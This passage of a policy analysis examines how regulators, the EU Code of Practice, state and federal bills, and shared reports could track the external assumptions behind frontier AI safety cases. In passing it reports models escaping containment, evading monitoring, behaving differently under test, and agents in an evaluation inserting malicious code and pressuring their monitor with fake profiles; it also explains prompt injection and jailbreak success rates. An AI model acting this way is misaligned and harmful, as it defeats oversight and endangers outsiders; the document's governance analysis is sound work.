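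The Scientific Panel, whose members started in June, contributed questions to requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The Commission announced no qualified alert in its account of that meeting, on 23 November.

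According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked the two companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This is close to how an authority might deal with a failed external premise, because the Commission was asking the companies how a finding that may have come from elsewhere affects their own models. Most of its other questions concern things that went wrong inside the companies.

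In November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders in an open letter to go further. According to Uuk's summary, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. They also called on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. This suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those stronger steps, at least publicly.

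The AI Office does some monitoring itself. In November it gave the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, a review of technological developments that covered AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board received a similar review two days later. If the AI Office published such reviews or sent them to signatories, Measure 2.1 would oblige signatories to consider any relevant information in their next assessments. At present this would be one of the simplest ways for the AI Office to help all signatories notice the same change.

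Lawmakers also amended the Act this year. The amendments 高 describes postpone rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and ban systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual content showing people without their consent. They do not fill the gaps in how providers respond to outside changes.

The Code could change sooner than the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which means by July 2027, and may issue guidance in the meantime. Replacing "reasonable amount of time" with a number of days would be a modest amendment. But signatories must agree to an updated Code before it applies to them, and they can withdraw at any time, so the AI Office cannot make the voluntary Code much stricter than the companies will accept.

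### Pooled forecasts

Under the Code, each signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. It does this for each systemic risk that has tiers, and explains its assumptions. It may draw on forecasts produced jointly with other providers.

In March 2026 the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, discussed pooling such forecasts anonymously. Pooling them could help developers check premises about rivals' unreleased models, because a company that would otherwise hide its schedule might contribute an estimate that nobody could trace back to it.

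Suppose five providers expect to reach a given level of cyberattack capability in 4, 7, 10, 15 and 20 months. If a developer's safety case assumes that no rival will reach that level within six months, the earliest forecast matters most, because one rival expects to get there in four. The median of 10 months would falsely reassure the developer, so a pool that published only an average would leave out the most useful forecast.

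The providers would also need a common description of the capability before they could combine their forecast dates. Each signatory defines its own tiers, and one company's third tier for cyberattacks may be another's second. Anonymity would be limited, because so few companies build frontier models that a participant might guess who submitted the other forecasts. A provider that wanted to appear less advanced could also submit a late date with little risk of exposure.

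It is unclear whether the idea has gone any further. At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July, the AI Office presented ways to support post-market monitoring with data on how people use a model, and participants discussed marginal-risk clauses. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports no decision on pooled forecasts. The Code already permits providers to produce forecasts together, so they could start without an amendment.

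## Could a regulator do the monitoring itself?

A regulator could monitor some of the outside conditions that safety cases depend on, but the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not assign that job to a regulator. They also do not require a developer to reassess a model when only outside conditions have changed. The three main federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models, but only one would have government staff test models.

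A regulator could check whether developers monitor outside conditions, or it could monitor them itself. To check, it could ask the hypothetical developer in the earlier example when it last estimated the number of attackers and what figure would make it reassess. The regulator would not need to know how many attackers there are. If it did the monitoring, it would estimate the number itself and could tell every developer to assume 600 attackers instead of 200. It would then need its own sources and analysts, and it would be accountable for the estimate.

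### What three states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which New York and Illinois define as companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*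 (2026), which rewrites the RAISE Act, repeats most of these duties, as does the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the first chamber.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reviews its framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Developer publishes risk assessments | With a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same |
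| Developer summarizes risks of internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule it chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| State reviews developments | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |
| Reassessment when only outside conditions change | Not required | Not required | Not required |

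Suppose a developer releases a model in January and reviews its framework in May, and another company publishes a comparable open-weight model in June. If the developer leaves its own model unchanged, these laws do not require it to consider the new model until its next framework review, the following May. Even then, it has to review its procedures, not recheck the safety argument for a particular model.

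The rules on incidents do not fill the gap. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but only if it involves one of the developer's own models. New York and Illinois also count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In the earlier example, expected harm rose from $20 million to $120 million a year, but each successful attack cost $100 million. If nobody was hurt, the whole increase would fall outside the definition.

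Both states also exclude risks posed by information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount a danger once somebody posts the information on an ordinary website, but not merely because a rival's open-weight model provides it. Whether the law covers a risk can then depend on an external premise about what is on the web, which somebody has to check.

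A developer can still bind itself by naming a rival's release as a trigger for updating its framework, since all three laws call for a description of any criteria that trigger an update. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties would help enforce a good assumption register, but they also give developers a reason to leave out precise triggers. New York's new office for the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask developers to list their external premises and the date they last checked each one, probably without a new law.

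Of the three laws, Illinois's goes furthest in checking developers' compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies its annual audit as a notable difference from the other two. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, can see unredacted documents, and reports on whether the developer has complied and how good its internal controls are. If the developer's framework included a trigger, the auditor could ask whether anyone had tested for it, but without one the auditor would have no duty to find out, for example, that the number of attackers had tripled.

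California comes closest to having officials study outside conditions, though for a narrow purpose. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence every year and recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That could help when developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. But a finding that attackers need less skill would not fit any of the three definitions.

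The yearly reports in New York and Illinois can include "any developments relevant" to the law, which is broad enough to cover attackers' skill. But the reports go to the governor and legislators, and developers have no duty to use them. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires its signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office.

### Which federal bills would make the government look

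*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills that were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not formally attached to the new bill. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

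| Bill | Who would test models | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | Approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit the pace of development, issue emergency orders |

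A regulator that sees test results from every large developer would almost automatically detect one kind of outside change, a rival's new unreleased model. Evaluators working inside several companies under the SAFE AI Act would know about such models before other developers did. They could tell a developer that its assumption about competitors was wrong without naming the competitor. They would learn much less from testing models about how many attackers there are or what they can do.

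The Great American AI Act, the long discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, included a clearer detection task. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a provision that would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a legal basis. CAISI's director would oversee assessments of American AI systems and competitors' systems. If these include foreign open-weight models, the assessments would cover the premise that no such model offers comparable help.

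Other proposals focus on the government's power to act. A House bill reported in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft reported in September would combine a power to block models with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A government with such a power would still need someone to tell it when to use it.

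The SAFE AI Act might at first give the Commerce Secretary the power to halt models without the staff meant to judge which ones to halt. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues note that the Secretary would get this authority almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the provisions for evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would be without that staff for about a year and a half.

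Anthropic has proposed tighter limits on what an agency may act on. Its Advanced AI Framework of June (Anthropic, 2026) recommends that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, including the threat models they track, and that an independent evaluator review the report. One of the framework's options for preventing overreach would bar the agency from seeking remedies "based on its own assessment of risk". The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, a poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator.

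Suppose that, under that option, an intelligence service learns in August that the number of capable attackers has tripled. The regulator could not restrict a model on that basis. It would have to wait for the developer or the evaluator to reach the same conclusion, possibly until the next risk report. The limit protects developers from arbitrary orders, which is a reasonable aim, but it also prevents the government from acting directly on its best information.

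In October, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Officials could presumably bring their own evidence, which is an advantage over the June option. But a steady rise in the number of attackers would rarely make a catastrophic risk look imminent.

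### Restricting access before there is a law

In mid-2026 the US government asked Anthropic and OpenAI to limit access to new models over security concerns, a marked change of attitude. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April.

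The government had no licensing law for AI models to back its request. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already treat official approval as something they need. CAISI has no statute of its own either, and exists because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company is formally free to refuse a request, but one that deals with the government every week may find that hard to do.

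A government that acts this way can move quickly because it doesn't have to read a safety case first. But the developer may learn only that officials are worried, not which premise they think has failed. The developer then can't correct its safety case, and rivals that rely on the same premise learn even less. An informal request also needs no end date and gives the company nothing to appeal. Anthropic's framework suggests that a law could address this by having emergency restrictions lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them, and by letting developers challenge restrictions through a fast review.

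Since September the administration has placed more emphasis on checks inside the companies. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. A White House AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

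Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). These auditors could ask whether a company keeps its assumptions current, but the commitments don't obviously make anyone responsible for watching attackers.

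### What a regulator can know and compel

Intelligence services can learn about hostile states and criminal groups by means that companies are not allowed to use. A government can also tell people what to assume, as a recent warning shows. Hashim and colleagues report that in the week of 4 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence and code-making, urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. This gave anyone whose safety argument relied on older encryption a reason to revisit that argument. However, the NSA issued its warning after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is weak evidence that secret intelligence lets the government see threats earlier.

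A regulator's ability to compare reports from different companies may matter more. New York's office will receive summaries of internal risks from every large developer in its scope. If three of five developers described models that had learned to evade the same kind of monitoring, the office would have evidence of a pattern that no single company could see.

A regulator can also make every developer pay, which is Olson's remedy of compulsion. New York and Illinois will charge large developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering their laws. If a state also charged them for monitoring, none of them could free ride, and they would not have to agree among themselves first.

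### Where a regulator may fall short

Expertise is the most immediate constraint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal requirement to assess models before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute also points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch.

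A rough calculation suggests that a regulator could do the monitoring itself. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about a day a week for three months, or about 78 working days. If five developers each released six models a year, and each model needed a review of that size, the reviews would take 2,340 working days a year, enough to occupy about 11 full-time reviewers. A government could afford 11 people, but it might struggle to hire the right ones because the companies want them too. Monitoring a premise that several safety cases share would involve less duplicated work, because one good estimate of attackers' skill would serve all 30 reviews.

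A regulator's dependence on company data, such as records of suspicious requests, is harder to fix. State laws give officials summaries, and developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. Under Illinois's engrossed text, the auditor sees unredacted material, but the state agency and the attorney general get a redacted audit report, so a private firm could know more than the authority that enforces the law. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, would reduce the problem. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. However, monitors who work inside a company for years could come to share its point of view.

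Plenty of evidence shows that the industry tries to influence the rules. Anthropic drafted its own bill, six companies signed the accord that sets their commitments, and the trade group NetChoice objected that auditing and data-sharing under the FRONTIER Act could put trade secrets at risk. This lobbying doesn't show that companies have captured a regulator. Companies also don't all push the same way. Anthropic's framework proposes mandatory outside evaluation and would let states keep their own laws unless Congress passes a rigorous federal one. A regulator that published the reasoning behind its assumptions would make undue influence easier to notice, at least where the evidence was not secret.

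Fear of blame could make a regulator too cautious. In the earlier example, a restriction made sense for society if the chance that the premise had failed was above 5%. Suppose an official expects full blame for a missed attack but hardly any for lost sales, and so counts only a tenth of the cost of a needless restriction. The official's threshold would fall to about 0.5%. A tip with a 2% chance of being right would then lead to a restriction that does more harm than good on average.

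The same fear might instead keep officials quiet, because a published figure can be publicly proven wrong. These predictions are based on officials' incentives, and AI regulation is too new to test them. Publishing a range with an expiry date would help with both problems, since nobody could fairly expect a March estimate to hold in December.

Changes of government have already altered US policy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how Washington came to oppose state regulation of frontier AI out of concern about overregulation. Positions on state law have also changed quickly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, while the December bills leave stronger state laws in place. A secretary can create CAISI by decision and can presumably shrink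 it the same way. A statute would make it harder to shrink, and California's yearly review continues whoever is president. But a long-running programme to track attackers needs stable funding as well as a legal basis.

Jurisdiction limits a regulator's enforcement more than its monitoring. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so a foreign developer with no business there could publish an open-weight model without facing a fine. A New York official could still download and test the model, then tell local developers that a premise of their safety cases had failed. But the official could demand changes only from developers the law covers, whose models might be better guarded than the foreign one.

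### Would developers stop looking?

In the epidemic model described earlier, outside money for surveillance displaces a country's own spending. The state laws give developers a legal reason to cut back in the same way if a regulator does the monitoring. All three ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a regulator announces that there are 200 capable attackers. A developer that repeats the figure would have a good defence if it turned out to be wrong, unless its own investigators had counted 600. It may therefore be safer for the developer not to do its own count.

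Treating the official figure as a minimum would not be enough. A developer that had to use the worse of the official figure and its own would gain nothing by monitoring conditions itself, and might have to tighten its safeguards if it did. It therefore needs a separate duty to monitor. A regulator that tells developers what to assume still has to check that they carry out this duty, or at least have an auditor do so.

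Developers who rely on an official figure also share its mistakes. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly trusting a premise, there is a 41% chance that at least one is wrong, but only a one in 100,000 chance that all five are. If all five copy a regulator that is wrong 10% of the time, both chances become 10%. For misuse, the shared figure may still be safer, because attackers can go to whichever developer has made the mistake. But a developer that has stopped counting attackers will not discover that the regulator's count is too low, which is a good reason to require developers to report evidence against the official figure and to protect them when they do.

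## What can shared public reports such as the International AI Safety Report supply?

A shared baseline is a public assessment of AI capabilities and threats that many safety cases can cite. Much like a regulator's official estimate, it gives developers a common reference, but they are not obliged to use it. The International AI Safety Report is the best-known example. It is a good guide to what the evidence can support, but it is published too rarely, and its findings are too general, to warn a developer that a particular safety case has failed.

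### Who is behind the report

Governments asked for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and leads a team of more than 30 writers, most of them from universities, research institutes and non-profit groups. The Expert Advisory Panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has one member nominated by each of 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries). The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content.

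China nominated a member and the United States did not, although by one count US developers produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft.

The British government owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 people in the secretariat, which suggests that Britain bears much of the cost. The other five work at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

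The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Its aim is to give policymakers in different countries the same evidence while leaving them free to follow their own communities' values and needs. This probably also helps to keep governments' support, since countries that disagree about AI policy would find it hard to endorse a document that recommended specific laws. The report can therefore help people detect and verify a change in the conditions a safety case depends on, but it does not assess whether any developer's argument still holds.

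### Two reports and two updates

Bengio's team published the first report in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026, the date of PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Two shorter Key Updates appeared in between. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, was published on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The second, Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), was published on 25 November and covers technical safeguards and risk management.

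When they published the first update, the chair and the two lead writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that updates were needed because the field was moving far too fast for a single annual report. Between January and August 2025, the software tasks that the best systems could complete half of the time had grown from ones that would take a person about 40 minutes to ones that would take more than two hours. In one study, leading models' first attempts to write a working attack on a known software flaw succeeded almost 30% of the time, up from below 10% earlier in the year.

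No third update seems to have followed the February 2026 report. The Australian department still counted only two updates when it revised its page for the *Second key update* (2025) on 1 June 2026.

The 2026 report used evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 all of it was at least a year old. If the report stays annual, with two months between the cutoff and publication, a change just after one cutoff will take 14 months to appear in it, and the average wait will be eight months. With an update every three months and the same preparation time, the longest wait would fall to five months and the average to three and a half. Expected harm in the earlier worked example accrues at $120 million a year, which comes to $45 million over the four and a half months cut from the average wait.

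### Testing the report on three premises

The assumption register in the earlier example listed three external premises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers all of them, but not in the terms a safety case needs.

| Premise | What the writers found | Newest dated evidence | Use as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model offers comparable help | The best open-weight models are up to about a year behind the best closed ones | Models released in August 2025 | Can set a date for review |
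| Attacks take scarce skill and money | AI makes some attacks easier, but its effect on total harm is uncertain | A company's report from November 2025 | Can justify a review, but gives no threshold |
| Rivals keep comparable safeguards | Safeguards vary widely between developers | Attack tests on models released up to August 2025 | Too general and too old |

**Open-weight models.** The estimate of the gap comes from Epoch AI, a research organization whose index combines scores from 39 benchmarks. The hypothetical developer wanted to know whether any open-weight model scored within 10% of its own model's score on tests of attack planning. An average over general benchmarks cannot show this, because a model can be much closer to the frontier in one skill than in others.

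The estimate is still useful for planning. If the developer's model is as good as the best closed models when it is released, open-weight models might match it about a year later, so the developer could let the premise expire after, say, nine months unless its own testers renew it. If the model is four months behind the best closed models at release, the expected lead is only eight months, and the premise should expire earlier.

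The comparison with chatbots also leaves out specialized tools, which an attacker might use for a step that a guarded chatbot refuses. The International AI Safety Report cites a study of AI tools for biology that rated 23% of the best performers as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both potentially dangerous and free to download.

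The International AI Safety Report found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. In a November 2025 case, an attacker automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Underground markets also sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers.

The hypothetical register multiplied the number of attackers by their chance of success, and the International AI Safety Report gives neither figure. It cites an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks but describes AI's contribution as probably secondary. It also notes that some attackers would be unlikely to act without AI. On biological weapons, it reports that one model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The need for equipment and regulated materials, and the practical difficulty of the work, may still stop a novice, but the report leaves open how much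 these barriers matter.

A developer whose safety case assumed that laboratory know-how was scarce should re-examine that assumption after reading the 94% figure. But it would have to decide for itself how much to raise its estimate of the chance of success.

This premise also shows how quickly a careful finding can go out of date. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report noted that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), described agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked into companies. By September, the report's chair was describing agents that had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

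The episode shows that a model can manage without a skilled person at each step. It does not show that unskilled attackers can now do what these agents did, because the agents were not working for criminals. A safety case written in March could have cited the February finding correctly, but it would have needed a review in July, and the people who wrote it would have learned that from the news.

**Rivals' safeguards.** The International AI Safety Report compares 12 companies' safety frameworks, which saves a developer some reading. It adds that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them. The register's indicator is the number of hours testers need to get past a rival's safeguards. The closest match in the report is a chart of how often "prompt injection" succeeds within ten attempts. In such an attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to take over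 an AI agent. The success rate has fallen but remains fairly high.

The chart provides little evidence about misuse, because resisting hidden instructions is a different skill from refusing a criminal's request. The report also took the chart's data from a publication by Anthropic, one of the competitors. And a rival could loosen its safeguards the day after publication, and only a new test would reveal the change.

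### The UN's scientific panel

The UN now has a broader body of its own, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members come from all five UN regions, and its job is to give every member state an independent assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

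The next annual report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel also plans short briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues. These could be more useful for monitoring than the annual reports, because the panel could write one when something changes. For example, a brief on the July break-in could have reached developers while they were still deciding what it meant for their own models.

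The two bodies overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), and he also helped write the EU's Code of Practice. The UN nominated a member of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. To limit duplication, the report's 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright.

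This division of labour is sensible, and publishing the reports at different times of year could shorten the wait for news. But a developer that finds the same statement in both should not count it as two independent confirmations.

### What developers and reviewers gain

Public money pays for a shared report once, and anyone can use it for free. That removes the free-riding problem, at least for premises the report covers well. The evidence also reaches organizations that could never have joined a cost-sharing deal between developers, such as a small evaluation firm or a state agency with few staff.

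The International AI Safety Report is written by people who have no model to sell, so they lose nothing by concluding that attackers need less skill. But they are independent only in how they interpret the evidence. The report states that most evidence of attackers adopting AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence. AI developers publish much of this material, and they can report only the misuse they detect.

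A shared public report gives reviewers and developers a common reference. Suppose a developer's safety case states that chatbots give novices no practical help in a laboratory. A reviewer can point to the virology result and ask why the developer's model is different. The developer may have a good answer, such as filters that block these questions, but it has to explain the claim. Without a shared source, the two might spend weeks arguing over which studies to count.

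### What a public report leaves out

The International AI Safety Report is written without any right to see companies' private data. It notes that leading developers use internal models more capable than anything the public can buy, and that they keep much of their safety testing private. The report can therefore supply little evidence on premises about a rival's unreleased model or the share of attackers who get past a developer's own safeguards.

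A public report has to be least specific about some of the most important premises, because certain facts would be risky to publish even if the writers had them. For example, naming the open-weight model that best helps with a particular step in making a weapon would tell attackers which one to download. Researchers already withhold some results on biological and chemical weapons, and much of the relevant data is classified.

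Wide participation can also pull the text towards statements that everyone accepts. The International AI Safety Report does include disagreements, such as whether human extinction from a loss of control over AI is plausible. But developers can interpret a finding such as "remains uncertain" differently when they use it in a safety case. One could conclude that nobody has shown any harm, and another that harm cannot be ruled out. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, but the report does not oblige other companies to interpret uncertainty the same way.

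Bengio is blunter than the February report when he speaks for himself. He told the Security Council that the companies building the most powerful systems offer no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they admit. The difference may reflect the summer of serious incidents before he spoke, rather than committee work softening the report.

Governments' support gives the report standing, but they could withdraw that support. Britain could stop staffing the secretariat, or countries could stop nominating panel members. There is no sign that any government has changed a finding, and the panel's purely advisory role makes such interference harder. The United States has no nominee on the panel, which may matter more in practice because a US regulator would have less reason to use the report as a reference.

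Nobody has a duty to respond to the report's findings. A developer can read that attacks have become easier and leave its safety case unchanged. Signatories of the EU's Code must consider relevant information from the AI Office and from initiatives it endorses, but that covers the report only if the AI Office endorses it or passes on its findings. A developer also has to search a long report for the sentences that bear on its safety case's premises. A public vulnerability database is easier to use because it gives each software flaw its own entry, which a company can check against its products.

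### When many safety cases share one mistake

A shared report, like an official figure, can pass one error to every developer, and it can weaken outside review as well.

Suppose a developer working alone gets 10% of premises wrong, and a reviewer who does separate research catches 80% of these errors. Then 2% of the premises will be wrong without anyone noticing. If the developer and the reviewer both take their premises from the same report, the reviewer will confirm what the developer wrote, so the report would have to be wrong less than 2% of the time to give a better result.

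A mistake that several developers share is also hard to see from outside. Suppose five developers read in a report that open-weight models are a year behind, and all decide to recheck that premise 12 months after release. If the real gap in planning cyberattacks is five months, all five safety cases will be out of date for the remaining seven, and comparing them won't reveal the error. If the report instead overstated what open-weight models can do, all five developers might conclude that their own models added little risk and relax their safeguards.

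The International AI Safety Report can reduce this danger by giving ranges and dates instead of single figures. It already does something similar by listing gaps in the evidence in each section. Developers would still have to state those uncertainties in their safety cases, and they could easily reduce a cautious paragraph to one number.

For example, the 2026 report estimates that AI agents can *reliably* complete tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The first Key Update gave a figure of more than two hours, but for tasks that agents complete only half of the time. Which figure is right depends on the use. A business needs reliability, but an attacker can often try again, and three independent attempts with a 50% chance of success each give an 88% chance of at least one success. A safety case that used the half-hour figure for an attacker who can retry would badly underestimate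 what the attacker could do, even if it quoted the report correctly.

### The case for slow synthesis

Slowness has advantages, because early results often mislead. In 2025 one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students, then failed to solve any problems in a professional one. A developer that heard only about the first contest might have restricted its model, and one that heard only about the second might have relaxed. The International AI Safety Report considers both results and concludes that progress is uneven. Similarly, early experiments found that AI gave people little or no significant help with tasks resembling steps towards a biological weapon, but a later one found substantial help. The report explains that the early experiments had few participants and tested weaker models. Weighing results together in this way can remove some false alarms.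 In the earlier example, removing half of the false alarms was enough to make a developer act on the remaining alarms.

Bengio and his lead writers wanted to publish the Key Updates quickly while keeping expert input and international backing. They published two within six weeks, which suggests they can publish more often than once a year when they have enough people.

A report can also benefit from being non-binding. If a finding automatically forced companies to restrict their models, companies and governments would have a strong reason to fight over its wording, much as the threat of trade sanctions makes countries reluctant to report an outbreak. When others decide how to respond, the writers can record an unwelcome result without first having to defend a policy.

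Some of their findings also go out of date slowly. The warning that models can score well on multiple-choice tests by using shortcuts, or can recognize a test and behave differently, should hold for longer than an estimate of the gap between open and closed models, which may be out of date within months. Developers can use such warnings to choose better indicators for an assumption register, and get the current values from a source that is updated more often, such as an independent data tracker.

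## What do government institutes and independent evaluators add?

Government institutes and independent evaluators can test models and examine companies' private records, whereas the International AI Safety Report relies mostly on what others have published. They can therefore verify some premises directly and recheck them when conditions change. However, they usually need a developer's permission to see its unreleased models and records, and the terms of access can stop them from telling anyone else that a premise has failed.

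### What the UK institute can test

One premise in the earlier assumption register was that rivals keep comparable safeguards. The indicator for this premise was the time outside testers need to get past those safeguards, and AISI has measured almost exactly that. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. This took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

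Someone had to attack the models to get those figures, so a literature review could not have produced them. The same publication reports that the models AISI tested could complete about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024, which bears on the premise that attacks take scarce skill. The tests are now a year old, so a developer should want AISI to repeat them before relying on the results.

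Tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, AISI disclosed on 4 August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. The incident was evidence of what such agents can do without a skilled attacker directing them, but it also showed that an evaluator's own test can put outsiders at risk.

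AISI is part of the UK's science and technology department. It is not a regulator, and developers give it access voluntarily. Its work on safety cases is mainly research into how to write them. In 2024 AISI planned to work with two frontier developers and several research groups to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It also planned to look for weaknesses in the sketches. It did not propose to approve or reject a company's real case.

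AISI warned in that plan that a failed search for danger is good evidence only if there is reason to trust the search. This warning applies directly to external premises. If a developer's analysts report that they found no sign of novices using AI to plan attacks, a reviewer should ask where they looked and whether they would have noticed such use.

### The American institute and the international network

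CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, also depends on voluntary agreements with developers, but it does not need anyone's permission to test an open-weight model. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models were less capable than the American ones, especially in cybersecurity and software engineering.

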